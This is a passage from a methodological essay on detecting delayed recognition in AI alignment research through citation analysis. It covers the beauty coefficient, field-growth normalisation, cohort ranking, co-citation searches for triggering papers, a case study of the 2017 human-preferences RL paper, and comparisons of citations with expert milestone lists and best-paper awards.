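Field growth could easily mislead a study of alignment. The real conference counts from 2019 to 2025 were 9, 26, 31, 48, 101, 370 and 744. If one in ten of these safety papers cited a particular 2019 paper every year, its yearly citations, rounded, would be 1, 3, 3, 5, 10, 37 and 74. That gives a *B* of 22 and an awakening year of 2023, even though the paper's share of attention never changed. A *B* of 22 is not far below 33, the level that put a paper in the top 1% in Ke and colleagues' data, where some papers had a century to build up a high value.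 Other 2019 papers with a constant share would also appear to awaken in 2023, and a researcher might waste time looking for an event that caused it.

#### What to divide by

The conference counts are probably the wrong divisor for a real study. They omit workshop papers, preprints, reports and posts, and *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* recommends reading the counts as a measure of how safety fits into mainstream machine learning. They may also exaggerate the field's growth, because some of the increase could come from safety researchers sending more of their work to these conferences. The divisor should cover the same literature that supplies the citations. For citations from alignment papers in OpenAlex, it should be the number of alignment papers in OpenAlex each year, and citations from forum posts need a separate divisor based on posts.

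Counting references is even better than counting papers, because reference lists have become longer. According to *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, the average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020. *The Memory of Science* (2016) recommends a "citation deflator" based on the number of publications, similar to the price indexes economists use to correct for inflation. This is much better than no correction, but it doesn't account for longer reference lists.

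Deciding how narrowly to define the field is harder. Among the conference papers, adversarial robustness was the largest area of safety from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) overtook it in 2023. An older interpretability paper could therefore gain a larger share of all safety citations merely because its topic became popular. Dividing by the number of interpretability papers would remove this effect, but if the paper helped make the topic popular, it would also remove the recognition that the study is meant to detect. It is useful to compute *B* both ways. If a paper has a high *B* under the broad divisor and a low one under the narrow divisor, it rose together with its topic, and the interesting question is then why people took up the topic late.

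#### The problem with the floor of 1

The denominator of *B* is never less than 1, so *B* depends on the unit used to measure the literature's size. In the example above, the literature started at a size of 1. If it instead started at 100 papers and grew to 3,200, the field-normalised citations would all be 100 times smaller. Every denominator would then be 1, and *B* would be 0.005 instead of 0.375, even though neither the paper nor the field had changed.

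Papers with years of no citations have the opposite problem. A paper with no citations for five years and then 10 has a *B* of 20. Expressing its citations in a unit a tenth the size raises the peak to 100 and *B* to 200. The *B* of a paper that always had a few citations would barely change. The choice of unit can therefore change how papers rank as well as their *B* values.

One simple solution is to draw the line through the field-normalised citations, convert it back into ordinary citations for each year, and only then compare it with what the paper received:

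$$B_F = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{F_t\,\ell_t - c_t}{\max\{1,\,c_t\}}$$

Here $F_t$ is the size of the citing literature at age $t$, and $\ell_t$ and $t_m$ come from the field-normalised series. The floor is again one actual citation. The result is the same whatever unit is used for $F_t$, and for the invented paper it is 0.375. A study that keeps the original formula should at least use the same unit for every paper and report that unit.

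### Dividing by field size or ranking within a cohort

Growth brings more papers to compete for citations as well as more papers to give them. The copying model by Simkin and Roychowdhury shows how these two effects combine. In its simplest version, each citation that a paper receives this year leads on average to

$$(1-\alpha)(1+\beta)$$

citations next year, where $\alpha$ is the share of references that go to randomly chosen papers from the previous year, and $\beta$ is the yearly growth in the total number of references. They estimate $\alpha$ at about 0.1 and $\beta$ at about 0.05, so the result is 0.945 and an average paper slowly fades.

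If references doubled every year, the result would be 1.8, meaning that an average paper's citations would grow by 80% a year while its share of all citations shrank by 10% a year. Even an average paper would therefore seem to show delayed recognition in its raw trajectory and decline in its field-normalised one. Authors in a field growing this fast probably cite recent papers more than the model assumes, which would lower the 1.8, but the two corrections would still disagree.

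There is some evidence for this competition. In *Attention decay in science* (2015), Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues found that yearly citations in most fields peak within two to seven years, and that the decline afterwards has become faster over the decades. When they measured time by the number of papers published instead of in years, most of the change in the rate of decline disappeared. Of the 1,329 safety papers accepted at the three conferences from 2019 to 2025, 744 came in 2025. Measured by these papers, an alignment paper from the beginning of 2019 would have aged more in 2025 than in the previous six years combined.

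A researcher can rank each cohort, meaning all the works in the study from the same year, by the citations received in each later year, and look for papers that rise from near the bottom towards the top. Field growth and competition from newer papers have little effect on the order, because every paper in the cohort faces both.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) uses two corrections of this general kind. For citations over three years and over ten, it divides a paper's count by the average for papers from the same field and year, and records whether the paper is in the top tenth of that group. A paper that is outside the top tenth after three years but inside it after ten has risen late compared with its contemporaries. In a small cohort, the ranking is safer than the comparison with the average, because one extremely popular paper can raise the average and make all the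 others appear neglected.

A large search by Bornmann, Ye and Ye (2018), in *Identifying "hot papers" and papers with "delayed recognition" in large-scale datasets*, suggests that some late rises survive this type of correction. For each year, they divided a paper's citations by the average for papers in its field that were cited that year. They then looked for papers that stayed below 0.4 times the average until shortly before a late peak of more than 1.6 times the average. Among 5,371,589 articles from 1980 to 1990, they found 369 cases, or 315 after counting papers in more than one field only once, which is well under one in 10,000. The exact rate depends on the thresholds, but growth in the number of citations can't fully explain the late rise of these papers.

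Ranking papers within a cohort also hides any delay that the whole cohort shares. If all the alignment papers published in 2017 had been ignored until 2022, their ranks would show no delay. This is a serious limitation for measuring how quickly the field recognizes valuable work. Ranks are also unstable in small cohorts. The nine conference papers from 2019 have only nine possible ranks, and in a year when most of them have one citation or none, a single extra citation could move a paper from last place to first.

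| | Dividing by field size | Ranking within a cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the citing literature | Removed, if the divisor is right | Removed |
| Competition from newer papers | Kept | Mostly removed |
| The usual decline with age | Kept | Mostly removed |
| Delay shared by the whole cohort | Kept | Removed |
| Size of the late rise | Kept | Lost |

A study of alignment research should use both corrections. Dividing by field size shows whether a paper gained a larger share of the field's attention, and ranking shows whether it overtook papers published at the same time. A paper that gained share and overtook its contemporaries is a much better candidate for delayed recognition than one with a high raw *B*. Researchers have also tested age-corrected rankings on known milestone papers, which gives some independent reason to use them.

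### Alternatives to the beauty coefficient

*B* has two other faults to check for. One is that a single year determines the peak, and therefore the whole line. Suppose the invented paper stays at 100 citations a year from age 5 to age 10. If we count the first of those years as the peak, *B* remains 24. But if the paper gets one more citation at age 10, the peak moves to that year, the line becomes much flatter, and *B* falls by almost two thirds, to 8.7.

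The other fault is that *B* can be higher for a paper whose citations came earlier. For example, a paper with yearly citations of 0, 1, 3 and 12 has a *B* of 4.7, while one with 0, 3, 1 and 12 has a *B* of 7.3, even though the first received its citations later. This happens because a count of 1 adds more to *B* at age 2, when the line has reached 8, than at age 1, when it is at 4. Du and Wu (2018), in *A parameter-free index for identifying under-cited sleeping beauties in science*, discuss a twenty-year example with the same problem, in which the later paper has a *B* of 164.75 and the earlier one 177.95.

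Du and Wu propose an index called $B_{cp}$, which uses the cumulative share of a paper's citations. If $s_t$ is the share of all its citations that the paper has received by age $t$, and $n$ is its age when the data end, then

$$B_{cp} = \sum_{t=0}^{n} \left( s_0 + \frac{1-s_0}{n}\,t - s_t \right)$$

The line now goes from the first year's share to 100% in the last year, and the formula adds up the gaps without dividing them. For the two short trajectories above, $B_{cp}$ is 0.69 for the later paper and 0.56 for the earlier one, so it ranks them correctly. Because $B_{cp}$ uses shares, it doesn't depend on the unit or on a single peak year.

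$B_{cp}$ still needs a correction for growth. For the invented paper, it falls from 1.49 out of a possible 2 with raw citations to 0.65 after dividing by the size of a literature that doubles every year. This is a smaller drop than for *B*, because the line in $B_{cp}$ represents equal citations every year, while the line in *B* represents a steady rise. A paper that steadily gains a larger share of the field's attention therefore counts as late under $B_{cp}$ but not under *B*. Either definition is defensible, but researchers need to choose one before looking at the results.

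Du and Wu compared *B* and $B_{cp}$ on 20,000 articles from *Science* and *Nature* with at least 200 citations each. The two indices shared 133 of their 200 highest-scoring articles. Articles that made only the $B_{cp}$ list had received an average of 28% of their citations before the awakening, compared with 42% for those that made only the *B* list. Du and Wu take this as a sign that $B_{cp}$ works better, but the comparison is somewhat circular because each index finds the awakening year in its own way. For one paper, the two awakening years were four years apart.

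The main drawback of $B_{cp}$ is that it ignores how many citations a paper eventually received. A paper with five citations, all in the latest year, gets the highest possible score for its age. Any search with $B_{cp}$ therefore needs a minimum citation count, which brings back the kind of threshold both indices were supposed to avoid.

Ye and Bornmann (2016), in *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences*, objected that *B* considers only one peak. They separately measured the steepness of the lines from the origin to an early peak and to a late one, so that they could also identify papers with early bursts of citations. With several added cut-offs, they classified 126 of 166,870 natural science articles from 1980 (about 0.08%) as typical sleeping beauties. Yadav, Scholz and Pervin (2023), in *Revisiting Sleeping Beauties in Science*, proposed another coefficient because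 the existing ones depended on arbitrary thresholds or gave inconsistent values. *B* is easy to compute and to compare with other studies, and none of these alternatives has an obvious advantage for alignment research that outweighs this. A sensible approach is to use the field-normalised *B* as the main measure and check whether $B_{cp}$ identifies the same papers.

### Papers whose citations are still rising

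These calculations are provisional until a paper has reached its final peak. With data only up to age 4, when the invented paper had 40 citations, its *B* is 10. With data up to age 5, it is 24. If the paper then gets 250 citations at age 6, its *B* rises to 55 and its awakening moves from age 3 to age 4, so anyone who had already looked for the cause of the awakening would have looked in the wrong year.

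This was a modest problem for Ke and colleagues because most of their papers were old. Across all of science, 14% of papers with a positive *B* had not yet fallen to half their peak when the data ended, and about 60% of these were at their highest in the last year. Excluding the papers that had not yet declined made almost no difference to the overall distribution. Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues took a similar precaution when studying how long papers take to peak. Their data ran to 2010, and they excluded papers that peaked after 2005.

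Excluding unfinished papers would be a mistake in a study of alignment, because those still rising include the late successes the study is meant to find. The field has grown so much that many older papers may well have their highest raw citation counts in the latest complete year, and so look unfinished. Field-normalising helps, since a paper whose share of the field's citations has already declined no longer looks unfinished just because the field is growing.

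It's best to compare papers at the same age. For example, a researcher can treat papers from 2017 and 2020 alike by computing *B* from only the citations each received up to age 5. Repeating the calculation at age 8 shows which of the 2017 papers have a different *B*. A paper whose citations peak in its latest year should be labelled as such. The data for that year must be complete, both for the paper's citations and for the literature count they are divided by. Dividing a full year of citations in 2026 by a count of conference papers that omits NeurIPS would overstate the paper's share of attention that year, and could make it appear to rise late when it did not.

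## Finding out what set off a late rise

The best evidence about why a work's citations rose late is in the papers that cite it around its awakening year. A researcher can compare the citing papers from just before and just after that year, look for the later paper they most often cite alongside the work, and then read what their authors say about it. This is worth doing only if the rise remains after the corrections for field growth, because otherwise there may be nothing to explain.

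### Comparing the citing papers before and after

Three years on each side of the awakening is a reasonable window to start with. Van Raan and Winnink found in *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) that citations to neglected medical papers tend to rise slowly towards the end of the sleep before they jump. The papers that began the change may therefore be a few years older than the jump.

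The researcher labels each citing paper with its topic, venue and authors' institutions, then compares the counts and shares before and after the awakening. Suppose eight papers cite a work in the three years before its awakening, six of them about robotics and none about language models. In the three years after, 80 papers cite it, 20 about robotics and 50 about language models. Citations from robotics, the original main readership, have more than tripled, but language-model papers account for 50 of the 72 extra citations, so the researcher looks for a cause in language-model research.

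Garfield proposed an index of scientific citations in a 1955 paper that attracted little attention for almost 50 years and became popular around 2000. Ke and colleagues compared the titles of papers that cited it before and after 2000. The main new term was "impact factor", a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. The later authors apparently cared more about evaluating journals than about Garfield's original aim of helping people find literature.

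Citations to other old papers on the same topic can also help explain a late rise. Two of the 15 papers with the highest *B* in Ke and colleagues' data are about how liquids wet surfaces. They came out in 1936 and 1944, but their awakening years are 2003 and 2002, respectively. This suggests that interest in the whole topic revived, so looking for a separate prince for each paper would probably mislead. Ke and colleagues also found that the top sleeping beauties in physics fall into a few topics, and that papers on the same topic have remarkably similar citation histories.

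### Looking for the prince with co-citation

The usual way to look for a prince is to find the later paper that authors most often co-cite with the sleeping beauty. A paper co-cites two works when its reference list includes both, so a paper with *n* references co-cites *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 435 pairs if it has 30 references.

Suppose six papers cite a sleeping beauty in the years after its awakening. Four of them also cite a later paper, A, and five also cite a standard textbook. The textbook has the higher count, but only because authors cite it everywhere. One common correction divides the number of shared reference lists by the geometric mean of the two works' citation totals for the same years:

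$$\frac{n_{SA}}{\sqrt{n_S\,n_A}}$$

Here $n_{SA}$ is the number of papers that cite both works, and $n_S$ and $n_A$ are the numbers that cite each one.

| Candidate | Papers citing it and the sleeping beauty | All papers citing it | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 4 | 8 | 0.58 |
| Textbook | 5 | 500 | 0.09 |

Even a few co-citations can be informative, because authors rarely cite the same two works together. In *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective*, 84% of about 940 million pairs had at most two co-citations, and a pair with 16 reached the 99th percentile.

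The same study found 1,196 pairs of papers that authors rarely cited together for at least ten years and then cited together often. The pairs included 1,267 different papers, only 128 of which were sleeping beauties. Researchers can therefore be slow to combine two ideas they already know separately, and neither paper's citation trajectory will show the delay.

A serious weakness of co-citation is that it finds the works cited alongside a paper whether or not they had anything to do with its awakening. The three papers most often co-cited with Garfield's 1955 paper are also by Garfield, from 1972, 1999 and 2006. Ke and colleagues think Garfield's later articles triggered the rise, but the 2006 article can't have started a rise that began around 2000.

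To count as a prince, a paper should also have cited the sleeping beauty. Mir and Ausloos call van Raan's 2004 paper the prince of Garfield's 1980 essay because later authors so often cited the two together. But van Raan didn't cite the essay, so his paper can't have led readers to it through its reference list. Perhaps people writing about delayed recognition found both and cited both. Mir and Ausloos partly concede this when they describe a prince who glimpsed the sleeping beauty "without a kiss".

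Researchers can restrict the candidates by date, but the rule they use affects the answer. Miura and Sakata (2022), in *Storyteller*, accepted only princes published before the awakening year. One of their sleeping beauties was a 1974 paper by Osamu Shimomura and coworkers on the glow of a jellyfish, part of the research on green fluorescent protein that later won a Nobel Prize. They identified another Shimomura paper, from 1979, as its prince. Miura and Sakata had built on a larger search from 2021, which accepted papers from within five years of the awakening. That search matched the same 1974 paper with a 1996 paper about making the protein brighter. The usual account credits Martin Chalfie and Roger Tsien, who turned the protein into a marker for genetic engineering in the 1990s, but neither search identified one of their papers as the prince.

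Miura and Sakata concluded that the direct trigger tends to appear at or just after the awakening year, a period their own rule excludes. They also found a prince for all but 366 of 31,223 sleeping beauties. A method that finds a prince 99% of the time can't show whether a paper caused the rise at all, so each prince it finds is best treated as a candidate to investigate.

### What the general studies found about causes

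Many extreme sleeping beauties became famous outside their own discipline. Ke and colleagues used journals to assign every citation of the 1,000 papers with the highest *B* to a discipline. About 80% of these papers had received at least 75% of their citations from other disciplines, and papers with lower *B* had clearly smaller shares of such citations. In the social sciences, for example, hardly anyone noticed Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of conflict in a small group for decades. In 2002, Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman used Zachary's map of the group's friendships to test a method for finding communities in networks, and the map became a standard test case in network science.

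A study that counts citations from only one field can miss a late rise. Three physics papers were among the top 15 sleeping beauties in all of science, but they did not rank near the top when Ke and colleagues counted only citations from American Physical Society journals.

The 80% figure covers each paper's whole life, so it doesn't show that outsiders started the rise. Specialists may have revived a paper before other disciplines cited it in larger numbers. The 2021 search gives this idea some support. It matched 36,847 sleeping beauties with princes and defined fields as clusters of papers linked by citations. When the princes came out, 29% were in a different field from their sleeping beauty, compared with 38% for random citations from papers of the same years. Princes therefore came from the same field a little more often than chance would suggest. The two results are hard to compare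 directly because the studies define fields differently and the 2021 search includes many milder cases.

The 2021 search also tested whether an unusual citation could predict an awakening. For each pair of citing and cited papers, it divided the number of citations between their two fields by the number expected if authors spread their citations evenly. This ratio was about the same for sleeping beauties and their princes as for random citations, so it couldn't predict which citations would lead to an awakening, and watching for unusual combinations of fields wouldn't have helped a funder find neglected work.

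This is evidence against one way of predicting awakenings, but it is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. In a check against 16 pairs from earlier studies, the method identified 10 of the sleeping beauties and the accepted prince for only 4 of those 10, even though a different paper counted as a match if it shared an author with the accepted prince. If many of the 36,847 princes are wrong, the errors could have hidden a real difference.

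Sometimes wider events or trends cause a late rise, rather than a single paper. In the 2021 search, COVID-19 was the category with the most sleeping beauties, with 158. One was a 2008 study of the SARS virus in mice, which had 26 citations up to 2019 and 306 by the time of the search. The method identified a 2020 paper as its prince, but people obviously read the study because of the pandemic. The search also identified a 2015 survey of deep learning as the prince of 18 sleeping beauties. The survey may have introduced readers to those papers, or the deep learning boom may have raised citations to all of them, including the survey.

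Practical uses might be another cause of a late rise. Van Raan found in 2015 that more than half of sleeping beauties were application-oriented. *Sleeping beauties cited in patents* (van Raan, 2017) then looked for patent citations to papers that had at most one citation a year for ten years and at least five a year for the next ten. Patents cited 16% of the 389 papers in physics, 35% of the 265 in chemistry and 29% of the 367 in engineering and computer science, compared with about 4% of papers in general.

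Van Raan's comparison group suggests that patents often cite sleeping beauties mainly because these papers are highly cited, and that the long sleep makes little difference. The group consisted of 77,420 papers that met the same citation requirement in their first ten years, without any sleep. Patents cited 29% of them, compared with about 26% of the sleeping beauties when the three fields are combined. The patent citations are therefore weak evidence that inventors revive neglected research.

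The timing of patent citations is more useful for finding causes. In the three fields, the first patent citation came on average 12 to 14 years after publication, after the ten-year sleep had ended, but the range was 1 to 29 years, so some inventors cited the work before most scientists did. In medicine, van Raan and Winnink found that the share of sleeping beauties with a patent citation before their awakening was growing exponentially. A patent that came first might not have influenced any scientists, and patent examiners, as well as inventors, add references. For alignment research, the closest equivalent is probably the use of a method in a released model or a software library, which may leave no citation.

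### Telling three explanations apart

Suppose most of the new citations come from one field, and most of the citing papers also cite the same later paper. This could be because readers came to see the value of an old result, because new technology made the result usable, or because the work became the customary reference for a popular method. These explanations have very different implications for how well a field recognises good work, and the main way to tell them apart is to read the sentences that cite the work.

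| Explanation | Citing text that would support it | Citing text that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Readers came to see an old result's value | Authors discuss a specific claim or argument in the work, use it to answer their own question, or remark that others overlooked it | Authors mention only the name of the method |
| New technology made it usable | Authors apply the method and name the data, equipment or models that earlier researchers lacked | Authors could have done the same thing when the work came out |
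| It became a customary reference | Authors cite it once, in an introduction, in the same group of references that other papers use | Authors explain, modify or test something in the work |

Occasionally an author states the cause. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* mentions a 1985 physics paper by Matt Visser on extra dimensions of space. Many years later, authors began to cite it together with similar papers. Visser wrote in 1999 that interest had revived because so many physicists were now working on a version of the theory. His statement is better evidence than any co-citation count, but it doesn't explain why the physicists took up the theory.

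A useful test for a customary reference is to replace the cited work with another paper on the same method. If the sentence still makes sense, the citing author probably wasn't relying on anything specific to that work. The work may still be important, since a paper usually has to be useful to somebody before it becomes the standard thing to cite, but we can learn little from these later citations about why the rise began.

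Different explanations can also apply at different times. Girvan and Newman needed a real network with known groups to test their method, and Zachary had recorded one. Later authors may have used the same network mainly because everyone else did. It's therefore best to compare citing sentences by year, with more attention to the years around the awakening than to the peak. As with the inclusion rules, two people can classify the sentences separately, here with the dates hidden so that they don't unconsciously fit the sentences to the expected story. With citing sentences from Semantic Scholar, this takes a few days for one paper.

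### The 2017 paper on learning from human preferences

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) is the alignment paper that looks most like a case of a late rise set off by language models. Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of an AI system's behaviour and asked which was better. They used the answers to train a model to predict people's preferences, then trained the system to behave in ways that the model scored highly. They tested the method on Atari games and simulated robots, and the conference listed the paper under topics such as game playing, robotics and control. Developers later used the same general method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train language models such as ChatGPT. This later use does not show that researchers had ignored the paper until then.

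A test of whether papers from 2022 set off the late rise in citations of "Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" should date the paper from its first version. Christiano submitted that version on 12 June 2017 and the latest on 17 February 2023. A database that used the later date would make the paper appear newer than the 2022 papers.

Finding out what set off a late rise also requires citations by year, which the dated records of the paper's standing can't replace. Paper Digest's *Most Influential NEURIPS 2017 Paper* (2026) ranks the paper 15th among those from its conference, and Paper Digest's *Certificate of Recognition* (2026) says the ranking uses citations from research papers and granted patents. Riedel and Deibel's database could add only a citation total from around the end of 2020.

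A paper's rank or citation total is not enough to compute *B*, raw or normalised, or an awakening year, so the citing papers can't be divided into those from before and after that year. A paper ranked 15th in 2026 could have been cited steadily since 2018 or have risen suddenly in 2023. Earlier editions of the same ranking would help a little, because a paper that climbed a long way must have gained citations later than its contemporaries did.

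The yearly counts shouldn't be hard to collect. In 2026, OpenAlex's ready-made counts still go back just far enough to include the paper's first year, but counts rebuilt from the citing works will be more reliable.

The divisor for the normalised *B* needs more thought, because the 2017 paper's later citations probably come largely from language-model research that isn't about safety. Safety research roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2022, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page, but this other research has its own growth rate. Dividing by the safety literature alone could therefore make the popularity of language models look like a late discovery of the paper.

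The best known of the 2022 papers on language models is "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", which introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF. It meets the basic requirement for a prince because it cites the 2017 paper when it introduces the method, but in the same place it also cites a 2020 paper that had already used human feedback to train models to summarise text. A 2023 reading list for a robot learning course at UT Austin includes the InstructGPT paper, the 2020 paper and an even earlier application, "Fine-tuning language models from human preferences", from 2019.

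Researchers had therefore applied the method to language models a little over two years after the 2017 paper appeared. The 2022 papers may have made this use much better known, but they didn't discover it. This record doesn't show that the 2017 paper ever slept, and a paper that never slept can't have a prince in the strict sense.

The yearly counts could change that judgement. If the paper's normalised citations turned upwards in 2020 or 2021, the 2019 and 2020 papers would be better candidates for the prince. If they turned upwards in 2022 or 2023, and most of the new citing papers also cited the InstructGPT paper, that would be consistent with the 2022 papers having set off the rise. A researcher should then check the citing papers that cite none of the language-model papers. If citations from those rose just as fast, the cause was probably something else. The five-year window from the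 2021 search would be useless here because it would include almost everything published since the paper came out.

ChatGPT is the obvious alternative cause. It came out in November 2022, the same year as the InstructGPT paper, so yearly counts can't separate the effects of the two, though monthly dates might. A rise already clear by the autumn of 2022 can't have been due to ChatGPT, but one that began in 2023 could be due to either, because authors take months to write the papers that cite a new result.

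The citing sentences may be stronger evidence than the dates. The InstructGPT paper cites the 2017 paper for a method that it then applies to a large language model, which fits the explanation that new technology gave an existing method a new use. If a 2025 paper says only that developers train chatbots with RLHF and cites the 2017 paper for the term, the citation is customary. A sentence that credits the 2017 paper with popularising human feedback is harder to classify, because its author may have read the paper closely or repeated what other papers say about it.

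## Testing citations against later judgements of importance

A late rise in citations doesn't show that a paper deserved the attention, even when the cause of the rise is clear, and a valuable paper may never collect many citations. To test how closely citations follow importance, a researcher needs a separate human assessment, such as an award, an expert survey or a retrospective vote. The researcher can then check how many of the chosen works also rank highly by citations, and which don't.

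### A worked example

The judges should choose the important works without seeing citation counts, because otherwise the test partly compares the counts with themselves. The works should also come from the same cohort.

Suppose 100 alignment papers came out in the same year, and some years later a panel that hasn't seen their citation counts judges 10 of them important. Six of these are among the 10 most cited.

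| | Important | Not important |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 10 most cited | 6 | 4 |
| The other 90 papers | 4 | 86 |

Six of the 10 most cited papers are important, compared with about 4% of the rest. If citations had nothing to do with importance, we would expect only one important paper among those 10, and six or more would turn up about once in 30,000 tries. Citations are clearly informative here, so a reader with time for only 10 papers would do well to pick the most cited.

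The four important papers with fewer citations matter most for a study of delayed recognition, because any good work that the field has neglected must be among them, including any sleeping beauty that hasn't awakened yet. They make up 40% of the important papers, which is easy to overlook because only 4% of the less-cited papers are important.

The four are best examined separately, because a paper in 12th place is hardly a miss, while one in 90th place may be a serious one. Neglect is only one possible reason. Engineers may use a method without writing papers about it, authors may cite a later survey instead, or the panel may be wrong.

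Ten important papers are too few for a precise result. If we treat them as a sample of important work from similar years, a citation ranking that finds 6 of the 10 is compatible with a true share from about 26% to 88%. Judges also disagree, so it helps to ask a second panel. If the two panels' lists share only six papers, the citation ranking matched the first panel as well as the second panel did.

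### Milestone papers in physics

Physics is a good field for this test because journal editors have published lists of milestones. Mariani, Medo and Zhang (2016), in *Identification of milestone papers through time-balanced network centrality*, used 87 Milestone Letters, which the editors of *Physical Review Letters* had picked for announcing significant discoveries or starting new areas of research. They ranked these letters among all 449,935 papers published in the American Physical Society's journals from 1893 to 2009. Of the 87 letters, 83 were in the top 10% by citation count, compared with about nine expected by chance.

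This result is impressive, but the top 10% of such a large collection is about 45,000 papers, so a letter could rank far from the top and still count as a success. The editors also must have known which letters had become famous, since even the newest was 14 years old when the list came out and many had led to Nobel Prizes.

The four exceptions had a surprisingly large effect on the averages. Ranked by citation count, the milestones were on average 2.0% of the way down the list, but only 0.9% without the exceptions. One of the four, a 1958 letter called "Element No. 102", had only five citations from other papers in the collection. If a study reports only an average position, that figure may therefore mostly reflect a few neglected papers without identifying them.

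#### Weighting citations and correcting for age

Mariani and colleagues also tested whether it helps to give some citations more weight than others. PageRank, the method that Google originally used to rank web pages, is based on a hypothetical reader who wanders through the literature. In the version for citations, the reader follows a random reference from the current paper half the time, and otherwise jumps to a random paper anywhere in the collection. A paper's score is the share of time the reader spends on it. Leaving aside papers with no references, this is

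$$p_i = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \to i}\frac{p_j}{k_j} + \frac{1}{2N}$$

where the sum covers every paper *j* that cites paper *i*, $k_j$ is the number of references in paper *j*, and $N$ is the number of papers. A citation adds more to the score if it comes from a high-scoring paper with a short reference list.

PageRank favours old papers because references point to earlier work. The oldest 2.5% of papers in the collection had 4.6 times their proportional share of places in the top 1% by PageRank, and the newest 2.5% had none. To correct this, Mariani and colleagues took each paper's score, subtracted the average for about 1,000 papers published around the same time, and divided the result by the standard deviation of those papers' scores. They applied the same correction to citation counts.

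The best ranking depends on the age of the milestones, so a test on old milestones alone would have suggested that correcting PageRank made it worse. For each letter, Mariani and colleagues divided its position in a given ranking by its best position in any of the five rankings they tested, so 1 is the best possible result. Among the oldest 29 letters, this ratio averaged 1.1 for ordinary PageRank and 5.5 for the corrected version. Among the newest 29, it averaged 7.3 for ordinary PageRank and 1.7 for the corrected version.

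A fairer test ranks each letter at the same age, using only the papers and citations that existed when it reached that age. On this test, the corrected PageRank did better than raw or corrected citation counts at every age. It also did better than ordinary PageRank at first, but that advantage disappeared after 15 to 18 years.

Mariani and colleagues warn that the corrected PageRank probably undervalues sleeping beauties, but they didn't measure by how much. Their list of milestones would be a poor way to measure this. The 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, a famous sleeping beauty, ranks seventh in the collection by ordinary PageRank but isn't on the list because it came out in a different journal.

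#### When the experts choose mostly old papers

A later study, *Unbiased evaluation of ranking metrics reveals consistent performance in science and technology* (Xu, Mariani and colleagues, 2020), shows that an uneven choice of milestones can badly mislead. It tested rankings on physics papers, particle physics papers and US patents. The particle physics data had 829,708 papers and 310 milestones from a chronology compiled by specialists. Of these milestones, 230 were among the oldest 2.5% of the papers.

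Xu and colleagues then ranked the papers by age alone, with the oldest first. The top 1% of this ranking contained 70% of the milestones, more than the top 1% of any ranking based on citations, because the experts had chosen old papers.

The same thing could easily happen in alignment because the literature has grown so fast. Suppose a collection has 100 papers from 2018 and 900 from 2025, and experts name 10 important papers, all from 2018. Sorting the collection from oldest to newest puts all 10 in the top tenth. Sorting by total citations would probably look good too, since the 2018 papers have had seven more years to collect citations.

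To remove this advantage, Xu and colleagues gave less credit for finding a milestone from an age group that was overrepresented at the top of the ranking. If a group had twice its fair share of the top 1%, each milestone from that group counted as half. With this change, ranking the particle physics papers by age did worse than the several other rankings compared.

Each method's score is its performance relative to the best method in each of the three collections, averaged across the three. Raw citation counts scored 0.69, citation counts corrected for age 0.89, and PageRank corrected for age 0.98. Correcting for age improved the score more than switching to PageRank did. For alignment, this suggests first comparing papers of similar age and treating PageRank as optional, especially since it needs reliable reference lists for the whole literature.

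Xu and colleagues ranked each item by its citations relative to others from its year, but the top 1% still left out many milestones. It contained 70% of the physics milestones, 37.5% of the patent milestones and 20% of the particle physics milestones. A small part of the particle physics shortfall arises because the oldest fortieth of the papers includes 230 milestones but would have only about 207 places if each age group got an equal share of the top 1%.

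The same data show how a paper's age can be mistaken for delayed recognition. In particle physics, milestones with at least three citations took an average of 7.6 years to get their third, compared with 3.1 years for all papers with that many. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the milestones' age, because papers collected citations much more slowly when most of the milestones came out. In the general physics collection, where the milestones are more recent, they took only 1.3 years, compared with 3.6 for papers in general. Milestones there usually got some attention quickly, although a third citation is a very low bar for recognition.

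### Prizes for computer science papers

Best-paper awards at computer science conferences come closer to a blind test, because committees usually choose the winners before anyone can cite the published paper, although a preprint may be circulating. Wainer, Eckmann and Rocha (2015), in *Peer-Selected "Best Papers"*, compared winners with other papers from the same conference and year. They used Scopus citation counts for 19,421 papers from 12 conferences, including 168 winners, and Google Scholar counts for a sample of 1,577 papers from 17 other conferences, including 170 winners.

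In comparisons of each prize winner with each of the other papers, the probability that the winner had more citations was 0.72 in the Scopus data (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.77) and 0.78 in the Google Scholar data (0.74 to 0.81). A probability of 0.5 would mean no difference between winners and other papers. In the Scopus data, 51% of the winners were among the most-cited tenth of their conference and 64% were among the most-cited fifth.

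About half of the best-paper winners missed the top tenth by citations, and more than a third missed the top fifth. At one artificial intelligence conference in 2012, the two best papers ranked 59th and 174th. These rankings don't prove that the field overlooked the papers, since a committee can easily make mistakes when it doesn't know how a paper will be used. But such papers would be a good place to look for delayed recognition, because experts once thought highly of them.

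The committees might also have favoured famous authors, whose papers attract citations anyway. To check this, Wainer and colleagues compared each winner with other papers at the same conference that shared at least one author with it. The winner had more citations with a probability of 0.74, so the committees seem to have recognised something about the papers themselves.

The prize itself may have caused some of the citations. Wainer and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because winners from 2005 had about the same advantage as winners from 2011. They expected any boost from publicity to fade, which would leave older winners with a smaller advantage. This evidence is weaker than it seems because they compared total citations, and a paper that gained an early lead from its prize could keep most of that lead for years. Hill, in *Awards and citations at computing conferences*, notes that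 best-paper sessions are packed and thinks the extra exposure may well lead to some citations.

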